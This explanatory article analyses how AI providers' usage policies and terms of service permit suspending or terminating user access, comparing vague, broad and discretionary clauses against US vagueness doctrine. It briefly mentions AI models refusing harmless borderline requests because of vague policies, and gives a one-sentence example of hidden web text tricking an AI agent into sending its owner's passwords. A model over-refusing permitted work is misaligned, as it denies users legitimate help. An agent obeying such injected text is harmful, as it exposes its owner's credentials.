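# Vague and discretionary grounds for cutting off access in AI usage policies

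## How a usage policy becomes a ground for cutting off access

A usage policy, or acceptable use policy, is an AI provider's list of what customers and users may not do with its service. Typical restrictions cover malware, fraud, harassment and the sexual exploitation of children. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the policies of 30 AI developers as of April 2024 and counted 127 distinct restrictions, with 69 in Anthropic's policy and 14 in that of Writer, a smaller company. A user who breaks one of these restrictions may face a cutoff, meaning suspension or termination of access. A cutoff goes further than the refusal of a single request because it can close a person's account or stop a company's product from running.

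A list of prohibitions is binding only once it is part of a contract or licence. Klyman found that developers usually write it into their terms of service or attach it to the model's copyright licence. A model card, the information sheet that a developer publishes alongside a model, may also name unsuitable uses, but it is not an enforceable contract. A model behaviour policy governs what the model will produce, so a chatbot may refuse a request that the usage policy allows. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* states that a blocked output does not by itself indicate a violation.

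Twelve of the 30 developers released their main models for anyone to download. These developers can accuse a user of breaching the licence, but they cannot switch off a copy the user has already downloaded. Therefore, only providers that host the service themselves or sell it through a cloud company can cut off access.

### The chain of documents

For an individual user, the main contract is the terms of service. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), effective 1 January 2026, require users to comply with the company's usage policies and allow the company to suspend or terminate access, or delete the account, if it determines that a user has breached either document. The same clause also allows this without a breach, either when the law requires it or when use "could cause risk or harm" to OpenAI, its users or anyone else. The second of these grounds is a catch-all that covers conduct not named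 in any listed prohibition. Users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK have a separate contract. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November 2026, separately allow the company to withhold access where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or others.

Anthropic achieves a similar result through incorporation, which makes one document part of another. Its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), effective 8 October 2025, include the usage policy in the contract. Its *Commercial Terms of Service* for businesses and developers, as they stood in November 2026, incorporate the usage policy and several other documents, including a policy on supported countries and terms for specific services.

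Suppose an employee of a marketing firm uses Claude, Anthropic's model, to produce fake customer reviews. The usage policy lists fake reviews as an example of a deceptive campaign. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, an entry in a third-party tracker, dates the current version of the policy to 12 November 2026. Section D.2 of the commercial terms allows use only in compliance with the policy, so the firm has violated D.2. Section I.3 of the same terms lists a violation of D.2 among the grounds for suspension.

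Service-specific terms cover single products and can override the main contract. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated 13 November 2026, prevail over the company's other agreements where the two conflict. For business customers, OpenAI's Services Agreement (version of 1 May 2025) ranks the customer's order form highest among the contract documents and the usage policies lowest. If an order form expressly allows a use that the usage policies forbid, the order form should prevail. The agreement also binds each customer to the policies in force on the date of the agreement, the most recent order form or renewal, whichever is latest, so the policy on the website today may not bind a particular company.

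Customers who use a model through a cloud provider can be bound by both the provider's usage policy and the developer's. Amazon Bedrock, for example, gives customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS) access to models from several developers. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, a model's seller may attach its own licence terms, which the customer should read together with AWS's. An older version of Anthropic's terms for Bedrock required customers to follow AWS's policies, and Anthropic's current usage policy covers people who use Claude through a cloud provider. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes automated checks for violations of its own rules or the model developer's. A use that AWS would tolerate may therefore still breach the developer's policy.

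### From a warning to termination

If Anthropic suspects a violation of its usage policy, it may warn the user or "throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate" access. Throttling slows an account or reduces the number of requests it can make, a limit might remove one feature, suspension stops access but may be lifted, and termination closes the account. Anthropic does not specify in the policy which violations lead to which measures, so a user who knows that some conduct breaks the rules still cannot tell whether it will result in a warning or a closed account. OpenAI is no more specific. It says that a user who breaks its rules may lose access or "experience other penalties".

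Developers have also published little about how they enforce their policies in practice. In an earlier post with the same title as the 2024 paper, Klyman reported that in 2023 only 3 of 10 leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies, and only 2 gave users any justification when enforcing them. These figures are three years old and measure disclosure, not how often developers enforced their rules wrongly.

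In business contracts, suspension and termination follow different procedures. Anthropic may suspend a commercial customer as soon as it "reasonably believes or determines" that a violation is taking place. It promises reasonable efforts to give written notice and to restore access once the violation is cured, but it accepts no liability for the customer's losses. To terminate for a material breach, Anthropic must give 30 days' notice with details of the breach, and the customer can keep the contract by curing the breach within that period. But Anthropic may also terminate for convenience, without any reason, on 30 days' notice. The usage policy therefore has little bearing on whether Anthropic can end the relationship with these customers, and it matters in practice mainly because it gives Anthropic a ground for stopping the service at once.

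OpenAI's Services Agreement gives the company no general right to terminate for convenience. OpenAI can end the contract early for a material breach that the customer fails to cure within 30 days, but it can suspend access for any violation of the agreement or its policies. The agreement sets no maximum length for a suspension, so one could last long enough to do much the same damage as termination.

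Some governments require providers to have enforcement measures. Klyman notes that China's interim rules on generative AI, adopted in July 2023, require providers to act against illegal use, including through warnings, restricted functions and suspension. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose their acceptable use policies to regulators and to firms that build on the models, but does not require them to enforce those policies.

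### Who loses access along with a business customer

Many people use an AI model without having an account with its developer. For example, pupils may use a tutoring app whose maker pays for access to the model through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. If the developer suspends the app maker, every pupil loses the tutor, including those who did nothing wrong.

One pupil's conduct may be enough for the customer to lose access. Anthropic may suspend the customer's access if it reasonably believes that the customer "or any User" is violating the policy, and "Users" include the customer's own customers. The clause does not require Anthropic to act against the individual first, although it allows Anthropic to suspend only part of the services.

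OpenAI's Services Agreement lets the company act against one end user without suspending the whole customer. If an end user violates the agreement, OpenAI may ask the customer to suspend that person's account, and may suspend it itself if the customer doesn't act promptly. But the customer also promises not to "permit" end users to break the policies, and OpenAI may suspend the whole customer for breaching that promise. A customer could argue that it didn't permit something it never knew about, though it also accepts responsibility for all activity under its account, which supports OpenAI's side. End users have no rights of their own under the agreement, so a pupil who lost access to the tutor would have to complain to the app maker.

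Sometimes the customer, rather than the provider, ends a user's access. According to OpenAI's service terms, a customer's own administrators can suspend members of its workspace in ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations.

Large customers can negotiate these terms. The US General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, approved a version of the Services Agreement on 30 April 2026 in which OpenAI gave up breach of its usage policies as a ground for suspension. OpenAI can still suspend access when legally compelled or in a "Security Emergency", but only for as long as reasonably necessary. Few private users could get even this concession, which is limited because the standard agreement defines a Security Emergency to include any use that could reasonably result in a credible risk of harm or in liability.

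### Vague, ambiguous, broad and discretionary wording

People who object that a policy is "vague" may have any of four different defects in mind.

A term is vague when it has clear cases and also borderline ones that stay undecided after all the facts are known. OpenAI's consumer terms forbid "illegal, harmful, or abusive activity". Using ChatGPT to write threats to a neighbour is clearly harmful, and using it to plan a dinner is clearly not. A borderline case is a user who has it write a harsh but honest review of a small restaurant, which then loses customers. Two people can agree on everything that happened and still disagree on whether it was harmful.

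An ambiguous term has two or more separate meanings, each of which may be precise. For example, Anthropic forbids users to submit AI-assisted work "without proper permission or attribution". Suppose a student whose teacher has banned AI tools hands in an essay with a note crediting Claude. The student has complied if the phrase means "lacking both", but has broken the rule if it means "lacking either". Anthropic could remove this ambiguity by changing a word or two, but vagueness can rarely be fixed that way.

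A term's breadth is how much it covers. The same policy forbids using Claude's outputs to train an AI model without prior authorisation. This ban applies as clearly to a hobbyist who trains a small spam filter on those outputs as it does to a rival laboratory. The hobbyist may think the ban is too broad, but can't claim it is unclear.

A discretion clause lets the provider decide for itself whether to cut off access. For example, OpenAI may remove a GPT, a customised version of ChatGPT that users build and share, "at any time for any reason". The wording is clear, but the builder cannot predict a removal because the clause doesn't tie it to any particular conduct.

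A single clause can combine several of these features. OpenAI can cut off access for use that "could cause risk or harm." This ground is vague about what counts as harm, very broad about who might suffer it, and applies when OpenAI "determines" that a use meets it. Defining harm would make the clause less vague, but OpenAI would still decide whether a use met the definition.

### Rules, standards and open texture

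Lawyers distinguish rules from standards by when their content is decided. A rule's content is mostly decided before anyone acts, so a programmer can know in advance what a ban on creating malware forbids. With a standard, such as a ban on harmful activity, whoever applies it to a case decides most of what it means. Rules and standards differ in degree, and most usage policies mix the two. Both have drawbacks, which economists of law have compared at length.

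Even rules leave some uncertainty. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why in a 1958 article and in *The Concept of Law* (1961), using the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car with an electric motor. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of doubtful cases, where someone has to choose whether the rule applies. He called this "open texture", a phrase he took from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann.

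Hart traced the vagueness of rules to two limits on the people who make them. They cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they have not decided what they want in the cases they missed. Whoever banned vehicles from a park was thinking of cars and of quiet. When children bring a toy car, someone has to weigh a little of that quiet against their pleasure, perhaps for the first time.

The ban on malware has borderline cases of the same kind. It clearly covers a program that encrypts a hospital's files for ransom. It is unclear whether it covers a paragraph of ordinary English, hidden in a web page, that tricks an AI agent into sending its owner's passwords to a stranger. The paragraph does what malware does but contains no code. Before AI systems began to act on the text they read, nobody drafting such a ban had reason to decide whether it covered prose.

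The American legal scholar Lon Fuller replied to Hart, also in 1958, that even a rule's core meaning depends on its purpose. He asked whether a ban on vehicles in a park would cover a working army truck mounted there on a pedestal as a war memorial. Security testing poses a similar problem for AI providers, since a tester may write malicious code to find weaknesses in an employer's network. Anthropic exempts work that the system's owner has authorised, but an exemption of that kind helps only in cases that someone has anticipated.

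The dispute over vague and discretionary grounds comes down to whether users can know what will end their access and whether a provider can act on harms it did not foresee. A provider that prohibits only the uses on a fixed list would sometimes have no ground to stop a new kind of abuse. If it reserves the power to act on any risk, careful users may learn where the limit was only after they have lost their accounts.

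## Finding where a policy leaves the decision open

A provider can leave a cutoff open to judgement in several places, and the list of prohibitions is only one of them. A ban on creating malware is fairly clear, but if the provider can close an account because it suspects malware, a user who wrote none may still lose access. Five questions bring out most of these places:

1. What conduct does the provider prohibit?
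2. How sure must the provider be before it acts?
3. Who decides, and does the wording make that decision final?
4. Is there a catch-all ground?
5. What notice, reasons or appeal does the provider promise?

The answers can differ sharply within one contract, so someone who reads only the prohibitions may mistake an open-ended policy for a precise one. A reader needs to ask all five questions about the terms of service as well as the usage policy, because providers often put their broadest grounds for cutting off access in the terms.

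The reader also needs the version in force at the time of the conduct. OpenAI announced its latest usage policies on 21 October 2026, but the previous version applied until 20 November, according to its help page *We're updating our Usage Policies*. A use on 10 November falls under the older text. Anthropic shows no effective date on its usage policy, so a customer who expects a dispute should save a dated copy.

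### What the provider prohibits

A prohibition leaves little open if someone who knows all the facts can say whether it applies. Anthropic groups its prohibitions for all users under fifteen headings, each with examples, and many of the examples come close to that standard. A user breaks the policy by opening a new account to get around a ban, or by launching a denial-of-service attack, which floods a server with traffic until it fails. Anthropic also defines a minor as anyone under 18, in every country. Other examples call for judgement. Anthropic forbids content that would "trivialize" graphic violence, which might cover a dark joke in a crime novel. It also forbids "sustained and needless" cruelty towards its models.

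Some policies don't make clear whether a violation requires intent. Suppose a student uses a model to summarise a vaccine trial, misunderstands the result and posts a false claim in good faith. Anthropic forbids "false or misleading information" about health and science without mentioning intent. But the heading above that item is "Disinformation", which usually means deliberate falsehood, so the student could argue that an honest mistake falls outside it. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (last modified on 17 December 2024) limits its example about harmful health practices to claims made "in order to deceive", but the heading bans "misinformation", which usually covers honest mistakes too. Both companies could therefore decide for or against the student.

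The words that introduce a list can determine whether it is complete. Anthropic and Google both begin their lists with "This includes", so the items are examples and the heading is the actual ban. Under Anthropic's commercial terms, "including" is "not limiting", so a business customer can't safely assume that Anthropic allows whatever it hasn't listed. Under the same terms, section titles "will not be interpreted". If that extends to the usage policy, which is part of the contract, a business customer couldn't use the heading "Disinformation" to defend an honest mistake.

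OpenAI mixes closed and open lists. Under the heading "Protect people", it tells users what they "cannot use our services for" in a list that reads as complete. Under "Empower people", it bans uses that "manipulate or deceive people", but the list that follows begins with "including", so a manipulative use that matches no item on it is still a violation.

Most of OpenAI's items are only a few words long. To apply "academic dishonesty", a reader has to find out what a particular school allows, and "unsolicited safety testing" might cover a curious user who tries a few strange prompts. The section on training other models is much more detailed, which shows that OpenAI can draft precisely when it has worked out what it wants to stop. OpenAI forbids using its outputs, including labels, scores, rankings and rewards, as training material for models meant to replace its own. The ban applies even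 to a customer who never trains the resulting model, and benchmarking is allowed within these limits. OpenAI says the ban is for safety, because a copied model may gain the original's capabilities without its safeguards, but the ban also protects OpenAI from competitors.

Of the four companies, SpaceXSI (formerly xAI), which runs the chatbot Grok, has the vaguest prohibitions. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), effective 14 August 2026, allows people to use the service as long as they use it to "be a good human" and "act safely and responsibly". The policy then gives more specific examples of what it prohibits, such as undressing real people in images, forging documents and removing watermarks. But it lists many of its examples under "Comply with the law", including adversarial prompting, which need not be illegal, so a user who knows the law well could still break that part of the policy.

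A use that one company allows may be a violation at another. Consider an employer that uses a model to rank job applicants:

- Anthropic allows this if a qualified person "must meaningfully review" the ranking and the applicants know that AI was involved. It defines a qualified person as someone with the training or experience to evaluate the output, and with a licence where the law requires one.
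- OpenAI forbids automating high-stakes actions "without human review". It names employment as one of twelve areas, which it introduces with "such as".
- Google forbids automated decisions "without human supervision" if they have a material detrimental effect on a person's rights, with employment as an example.
- SpaceXSI forbids "high-stakes automated decisions" about employment and does not mention human review. The employer would have to argue that a decision is no longer automated once a person has checked it.

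Anthropic's rule is the most detailed and lists exclusions. For example, a model may grant a public benefit without human review, but granting a reduced amount requires review. Still, the word "meaningfully" leaves open whether a recruiter who spends ten seconds on each applicant has complied.

Open wording can also pass from one company to another. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, connects its users to models from several developers. In its AI acceptable use policy, as it stood in November 2024, JetBrains said that some restrictions were there to satisfy those developers and used language taken from their policies. A programmer who asked JetBrains what such a restriction meant would therefore have been asking about wording that came from another company.

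### How sure the provider must be

The verb in a cutoff clause usually sets how much evidence the company needs. Anthropic's usage policy has the lowest threshold of the four companies, because Anthropic may act if it "suspect[s]" that a user "may have violated" the policy. A suspicion is weaker than a belief, and here it need only be a suspicion of a possible violation. On its face, a single alert from an automated filter could be enough. The same threshold applies to every measure from a warning to termination. Suspicion is a sensible basis for a warning, which does little harm to an innocent user, but Anthropic doesn't promise in the policy to be any more certain before it closes an account.

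Anthropic uses different verbs in its contracts. Its consumer terms, effective 8 October 2025, let it cut off a user if it "believe[s]" that the user has breached them. To cut off a commercial customer, it must "reasonably" believe that there is a violation or determine that there is one. A consumer might argue that the terms are the main contract, so suspicion isn't enough. Anthropic could answer that the usage policy is part of the same contract and gives it a separate power.

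The wording also affects refunds. A subscriber whom Anthropic cuts off "due to a violation" gets no refund. If Anthropic ends a subscription for any other reason, it refunds the unused part to anyone who subscribed on its website. The refund clause refers to a violation, but the cutoff clause refers only to Anthropic's belief that a violation occurred. A wrongly accused subscriber may therefore have a claim to a refund even if the contract allowed the cutoff.

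Requiring a provider to reach a firm conclusion gives users little protection if the conclusion is only that harm is possible. Under OpenAI's terms for users outside Europe, effective 1 January 2026, OpenAI must "determine" that a ground applies, which sounds more demanding than "suspect", but one of those grounds is that the use "could cause risk or harm". Suppose a user asks ChatGPT which cleaning products give off toxic gas when mixed. Most people who ask this want to avoid an accident, but OpenAI could still determine with complete confidence that the answer could cause risk to someone.

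OpenAI's usage policies let it withhold access if it "reasonably believe[s] it necessary." The word "necessary" helps the user a little, because OpenAI might have to explain why a warning would not have been enough. But OpenAI doesn't need to find a violation, so a user who proved they had followed every rule could still lose access.

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page on enforcement with almost the same title as the policy, describes the highest threshold of the four. If Google "confirm[s]" a violation, it notifies the user, and repeated violations may lead to restrictions. Confirming a violation implies a second look after the first alert. Google uses automated systems and human review, but it doesn't promise that a person will look at every case. The restrictions may apply to the user's whole Google account, so they can reach further than those at a company that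 sells only AI.

Suspicion plays a part at Google too, but there it can lead to a closer look before it leads to a penalty. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, a page for developers who use Gemini models through its API, automated systems scan for violations, and manual detection covers projects that consistently show suspicious activity.

None of the four companies defines these verbs in the documents above, so any ranking of the verbs depends on their ordinary meaning. A ranking also doesn't show how carefully companies enforce their policies, since reviewers at a company that may act on suspicion could be more careful than reviewers at one that promises to confirm violations.

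### Who decides, and whether the decision is final

All four providers make the first decision themselves, as they must to stop an attack under way. The wording matters once the user disputes that decision. If a contract allows a cutoff "if you breach these terms", a user who shows there was no breach also shows that the provider had no right to act. If the contract allows a cutoff "if we determine" that there was a breach, the provider can reply that its right depended on its own determination, which it made.

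A discretion clause strengthens the provider's reply to a user who disputes a cutoff. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), updated on 27 October 2026, allow a cutoff if the company determines "at our sole discretion" that one of four grounds applies. JetBrains' policy had a milder version, which covered inputs or requested outputs that broke the rules "as determined by JetBrains". The word "reasonably" helps the user, because a judge or arbitrator can ask whether a reasonable company would have reached the same view. According to the copy of OpenAI's European terms on the tracker ConductAtlas, OpenAI must act "reasonably and objectively" when it makes its determination. The cutoff clause for users elsewhere does not include those words.

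Among these four companies, only SpaceXSI uses the phrase "sole discretion" for decisions to cut off access. The phrase doesn't appear in OpenAI's usage policies, its terms for users outside Europe, or Anthropic's usage policy. Anthropic's consumer terms use it for the company's decision to report a user to law enforcement, and its commercial terms use it for the customer's choices, such as whether to send feedback. Google's generative AI policy and enforcement help page don't use it, but a full check would also have to cover Google's *Terms of Service* (2026), the general contract for its services, effective 30 July 2026.

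Secondary sites are an unreliable guide to these clauses. ConductAtlas publishes what it presents as an excerpt from Anthropic's terms, giving the company a right to cut off users "for any reason or no reason, with or without notice". Those words are not in the consumer terms effective 8 October 2025. ConductAtlas also says OpenAI has a right to end access "at any time for any reason", but that wording is not in the terms effective 1 January 2026. Both quotations may come from other versions of the terms.

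The OpenAI misquotation changes the meaning considerably, because the actual terms list the grounds for a cutoff. The Anthropic misquotation is closer to the effect of the actual terms, because Anthropic may end a paid subscription for any reason, and a separate clause on changes to its services lets it suspend a user's access without notice.

Providers also decide who may do what the policy otherwise forbids:

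- Anthropic may relax its restrictions for some government customers if, "in Anthropic's judgment", the contract and safeguards are adequate.
- OpenAI grants case-by-case exceptions to specific partners after it has considered the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments.
- Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where "substantial benefits to the public" outweigh the harm.
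- SpaceXSI lets people test its safeguards if they have its written consent or belong to an official red team, a group that attacks a system in order to find its weaknesses.

Because of these exceptions, a user can't work out the limits by watching what others do. A company that sees a competitor use a model for some purpose may not know that the competitor has special permission.

A requirement to get permission can still be clear. OpenAI forbids national security uses "without our review and approval". OpenAI may be free to grant or refuse approval as it likes, but a customer knows whether it has approval and can ask before it starts. Security researchers can similarly find out in advance by applying for adjusted safeguards through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. A user who is unsure whether a use is "harmful" has no similar way to settle the question beforehand.

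### Where the catch-all grounds are

Catch-all grounds are easy to miss because they often appear outside the usage policy. Readers can look for them in the clauses on termination, permitted use and changes to the service. Phrases such as "any other conduct", "risk", "liability" and "any reason" usually mark such grounds.

Anthropic's general ground about risk is in its consumer terms, not its usage policy, so someone who read only the usage policy could miss it. The prohibited uses in those terms include any other conduct that Anthropic reasonably believes exposes it, its users or any third party to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". Such conduct is therefore a breach and a reason to cut off access.

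The clause covers much ordinary work. Suppose a journalist uses Claude to go through a company's public accounts and publishes an accurate article about its debts. The article damages the reputation of the company, which is a third party. Read literally, the clause covers the article, even though Anthropic's usage policy lists journalism among the activities that its surveillance rules do not generally prohibit. Anthropic might never use the clause this way, but the text does not rule it out.

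Anthropic's commercial terms have no equivalent ban, but they let Anthropic suspend a customer for reasons unrelated to misconduct. For example, it can do so if some change would cause a "material increase" in the cost of serving the customer, or if a supplier cuts off something Anthropic needs to provide the service.

SpaceXSI's list of grounds includes use that "could cause risk or harm" to the company, its users or anyone else, which matches OpenAI's ground almost word for word. Elsewhere in its terms, SpaceXSI reserves the right to suspend or discontinue a person's access for any reason "or no reason where permitted by applicable law", so it has little need for the four grounds in its termination clause. A separate provision for Europe requires "a reasonable and valid basis", though that basis can be a change in SpaceXSI's own business.

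ConductAtlas also reproduces a catch-all from Google's general terms, which covers conduct that causes harm or liability to a user, a third party or Google. If the copy is accurate, this ground is narrower than OpenAI's, because the conduct must actually cause harm or liability, whereas OpenAI needs only a possible risk. The tracker's record with Anthropic and OpenAI is a reason to check the clause against Google's own text before relying on it.

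### What notice, reasons and appeal the provider promises

A provider may promise notice, reasons or an appeal without promising the other two. Notice tells users that they have lost access. A statement of reasons names the rule and the facts behind the decision. An appeal gives someone a chance to reverse the decision.

Anthropic doesn't mention any of them in its usage policy. Its consumer terms allow it to act "without notice" and refer users to its support centre for information on how to appeal a suspension or termination. Business customers get details of the breach before termination, which is the closest thing to a statement of reasons in any of the four companies' documents, but Anthropic doesn't promise these details when it suspends a customer.

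OpenAI offers an appeal in both its usage policies and its terms, and promises to "work to make things right" after a mistake. It doesn't promise to notify users it cuts off for misconduct. Both OpenAI and Anthropic promise advance notice before closing an account that has been inactive for over a year, so someone who has forgotten about an account is entitled to more warning than someone who depends on one for work. A warning could give a fraudster time to finish a fraud, which explains the difference, but not why neither company promises to give consumers a reason afterwards.

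SpaceXSI may cut off a user "without notice" on any of its grounds, including 120 days of inactivity. Users can appeal through the company's general support address, and they get no refund unless the law requires one. Google makes the fullest promise to individuals. It notifies users in the product, by email or both, and those whose accounts are restricted can appeal through a link in the notice. Google makes these promises on a help page, so a user who wants to enforce them would need to check whether the contract repeats them.

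None of these documents sets a deadline for answering an appeal or promises that a different person will review the case. Not being told the reason for a cutoff may matter more. A novelist might use a chatbot to write a murder scene, research poisons and imitate a politician's speech, then lose the account without explanation. The novelist would have to defend all three uses in an appeal, and might still miss the one that caused the cutoff.

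### The four providers compared

The table gives the decisive words from each provider's terms for individuals outside Europe and from its usage policy. The entries for Google come from its generative AI policy and enforcement help page, except where the table names ConductAtlas.

| Provider and dates | Prohibited conduct | Evidential threshold | Who decides | Catch-all ground | Notice, reasons, appeal |
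|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: policy, 12 November 2026; terms, 8 October 2025 | Long lists of examples, many of them precise | "suspect" in the policy; "believe" in the terms | Anthropic, without "sole discretion" | "detriment of any type" | "without notice"; no promise of reasons; appeal through support centre |
| OpenAI: policies, 20 November 2026; terms, 1 January 2026 | Mostly short items; detailed rules on training other models | "reasonably believe" in the policies; "determine" in the terms | OpenAI, without "sole discretion" | "could cause risk or harm" | No promise of notice or reasons; appeal through support team |
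| SpaceXSI: policy, 14 August 2026; terms, 27 October 2026 | "be a good human", followed by specific examples | "determine" | SpaceXSI, "at our sole discretion" | "could cause risk or harm"; "or no reason" | "without notice"; no promise of reasons; appeal by email |
| Google: policy, 17 December 2024; undated help page | Lists of examples, several limited to intent to deceive | "confirm" | Google, without "sole discretion" | "harmful activities"; harm or liability, according to ConductAtlas | Notification; no promise of reasons; appeal by link |

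A provider needs only one ground to cut off a user, so the widest ground in the contract determines how much power it has. SpaceXSI's ban on undressing real people makes clear what users should avoid, but it doesn't limit the company, which can also cut off users for no reason. The same is true to a lesser degree of Anthropic's long lists. Users can learn from them which uses are likely to cause trouble, but can't treat them as a complete list of what might end access.

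What someone should focus on when contesting a cutoff also depends on the policy's wording. An Anthropic subscriber cut off under the usage policy may get further by disputing the evidence than the meaning of the rule, because many of the rules are specific. An OpenAI user accused of causing "risk" has more reason to ask what the risk was and to whom. A SpaceXSI user outside Europe would find little help in the contract's wording and would have to look for limits in the general law.

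### How common open wording is

Four large companies are not a representative sample, and surveys of AI policies have mostly counted things other than open wording. Klyman's 2024 survey is useful mainly as history, because all four companies have published newer documents since. Its count of 127 restrictions measures how many kinds of conduct developers prohibited. Writer's short list could cover as much conduct as Anthropic's long one if Writer drafted it more broadly. A count of prohibitions also leaves out thresholds and catch-all grounds, where Anthropic and OpenAI leave the most room for judgement.

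Klyman also found that usage policies affect how developers build and test their models. Meta trained Llama 2 using people's ratings of its answers, partly to reduce risks such as crime, hateful content and unqualified advice, which correspond closely to the prohibitions in the model's licence. Anthropic tested whether Claude 3 refused harmless prompts because it mistook them for violations of the usage policy. A vague term in a policy can therefore affect users before anyone reviews an account, since a model may refuse borderline requests that the company's reviewers would have allowed.

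Anthropic's test measured mistakes in refusing single prompts. A developer could test cutoffs similarly by having new reviewers examine a sample of closed accounts and decide how many of the users had broken a rule. All four companies now mention an appeal in their documents, but a published route for appeals doesn't show how many succeed.

Open wording doesn't guarantee that a provider will act, either. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, a January 2026 paper on the terms of several AI tools, begins with the illegal images that people were making with Grok. It reports at least 20,000 since 25 December 2025. The company, then called xAI, had announced that it would suspend users who made them, but in the paper's assessment little had been done to stop the abuse. That assessment relies on news reports from the first weeks of the affair, so it can't show how many accounts xAI eventually closed.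 It does suggest that abuse can continue even when a company has a clear case for enforcement and has promised to act.

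## Testing a prohibition for vagueness

Almost every rule contains some terms that are open to interpretation, so finding one in a usage policy doesn't show that the policy is defective. Deciding when a term is too vague to punish people under is harder, and American courts have used the void-for-vagueness doctrine to do it for more than a century. The doctrine lets a court strike down a law that people cannot understand well enough to obey or that officials cannot apply evenly.

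The void-for-vagueness doctrine rests on the constitutional guarantee of due process, which binds governments, not private companies. A user cut off by OpenAI or Anthropic therefore can't overturn the decision by arguing that the usage policy is unconstitutionally vague. But judges have developed tests for whether a law is too vague, and anyone can apply them to a private policy.

### Fair notice and arbitrary enforcement

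A law fails the fair notice test if an ordinary person could not tell in advance what it forbids. In *Connally v. General Construction* (1926), the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that made contractors on public works pay at least the "current rate" of daily wages in the "locality", under threat of fines or jail. Workers doing the same job earned different amounts, and a locality could be a town or a whole county, so the Court found that people of ordinary intelligence would have to guess what the law meant.

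Under the arbitrary enforcement test, a law must give officials enough guidance to treat similar cases alike. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the test to a California law that required people stopped for loitering to show "credible and reliable" identification. Police had detained or arrested Edward Lawson under this law about 15 times in less than two years. The state's lawyers confirmed that a person broke the law unless the officer was "satisfied" with the identification, so one officer might accept a jogger's name and address while another might question him about his route. The Court struck the law down and said that guidelines for enforcement matter even more than notice.

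A clause that allows a cutoff "if we determine" that a use is harmful works much like the California law, because the user complies only if the provider is satisfied. A high evidential threshold doesn't solve this. California officers needed reasonable suspicion of a crime before they could stop anyone, which the Court accepted as a real limit on the stop, but they had no standard for judging the identification that followed. Similarly, a provider that acts only on a "reasonable belief" has set a level of certainty without defining what it must believe the user has done.

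In *Papachristou et al. v. City of Jacksonville* (1972), the Court struck down a vagrancy ordinance that failed both tests. The ordinance gave no fair notice, covered normally innocent activities and left the police "almost unfettered discretion".

A law can also pass with quite open wording, as *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972) shows. In 1969 about 200 people demonstrated beside a high school in Rockford, Illinois, over the grievances of Black students. Police arrested 40 of them, including Richard Grayned, who received a $25 fine for breaking an ordinance against wilfully making any "noise or diversion" that "disturbs or tends to disturb" a school in session. The Court called the question close but upheld the ordinance. It read the ordinance as requiring the city to prove that:

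- the noise was incompatible with normal school activity;
- the noise caused the disruption;
- the person made it wilfully.

The Court contrasted this with a Cincinnati ordinance it had struck down a year earlier, which banned groups on the pavement from being "annoying to persons passing by". Although the dictionary definitions of "disturbs" and "annoying" are about equally vague, a demonstrator and a police officer can both check whether lessons have stopped, whereas annoyance depends on who walks past.

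The Court also warned that unclear laws lead people to avoid more than the law forbids, a particular concern when the law affects speech. A nurse who isn't sure whether a chatbot's provider treats questions about overdoses as "harmful" may stop asking them, even if the provider would not have objected.

### How strict the tests are

Courts apply these tests more strictly to some laws than to others. The main explanation comes from *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside, Hoffman Estates* (1982). An Illinois village required shops to get a $150 licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". The Flipside, a shop that sold records, jewellery and pipes, challenged the ordinance before the village enforced it, and lost.

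The Court explained that it tolerates more vagueness in business regulation, partly because businesses can read the rules in advance and ask what they mean. It also tolerates more when the penalty is civil rather than criminal. A vague law is easier to defend if it requires intent, but it faces a stricter test if it threatens free speech or another constitutional right.

The "marketed for use" part of the ordinance shows how requiring intent can make a rule less vague. A shopkeeper can hardly market a pipe for smoking cannabis by accident, and the Flipside had displayed *Marijuana Grower's Guide* close to its pipes. The Court agreed that the word "paraphernalia" alone would give little warning, but the village attorney's guidelines helped by naming particular items, such as clips for holding the end of a cannabis cigarette. The Court also noted that the village could issue further rules to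 narrow the doubtful parts.

The Court was more cautious about enforcement. The village's own officials had disagreed about what the ordinance covered, and they relied heavily on police judgement. The Court accepted the risk of arbitrary enforcement because nobody had enforced the ordinance yet. It would be harder to use the same reasoning to defend a provider with a record of inconsistent cutoffs.

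Rice, in *Reforming Variable Vagueness*, calls the Court's categories "blunt". They fit AI accounts poorly. For example, a small publisher might use a model to edit political books. It is a business and the worst penalty it faces is losing a service, which favours a lenient test, but its work is also speech, which favours a strict one.

In *Hoffman Estates* the Court also held that a person whose own conduct the law clearly covers can't complain that it is vague for others. *Johnson v. United States* (2015) rejected the broader idea that a law survives a vagueness challenge if it clearly covers even one case. The federal statute in *Johnson* set a 15-year minimum sentence for some gun offenders with three earlier convictions for violent felonies or serious drug offences. Violent felonies included any crime involving conduct that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another".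 To apply that clause, judges had to imagine the ordinary way of committing each crime and then decide whether it was risky enough. The Court struck the clause down but did not doubt laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what someone actually did.

The distinction between an imagined user and real conduct helps in judging OpenAI's rule that it may cut off access for use that "could cause risk or harm". Suppose someone asks which common plants are poisonous to dogs. If OpenAI cuts off their access because it thinks people who ask this are often dangerous, it is judging an imagined user. If it does so because this user has also described a quarrel over a neighbour's barking dog, its decision rests on real conduct, and the user has something specific to dispute.

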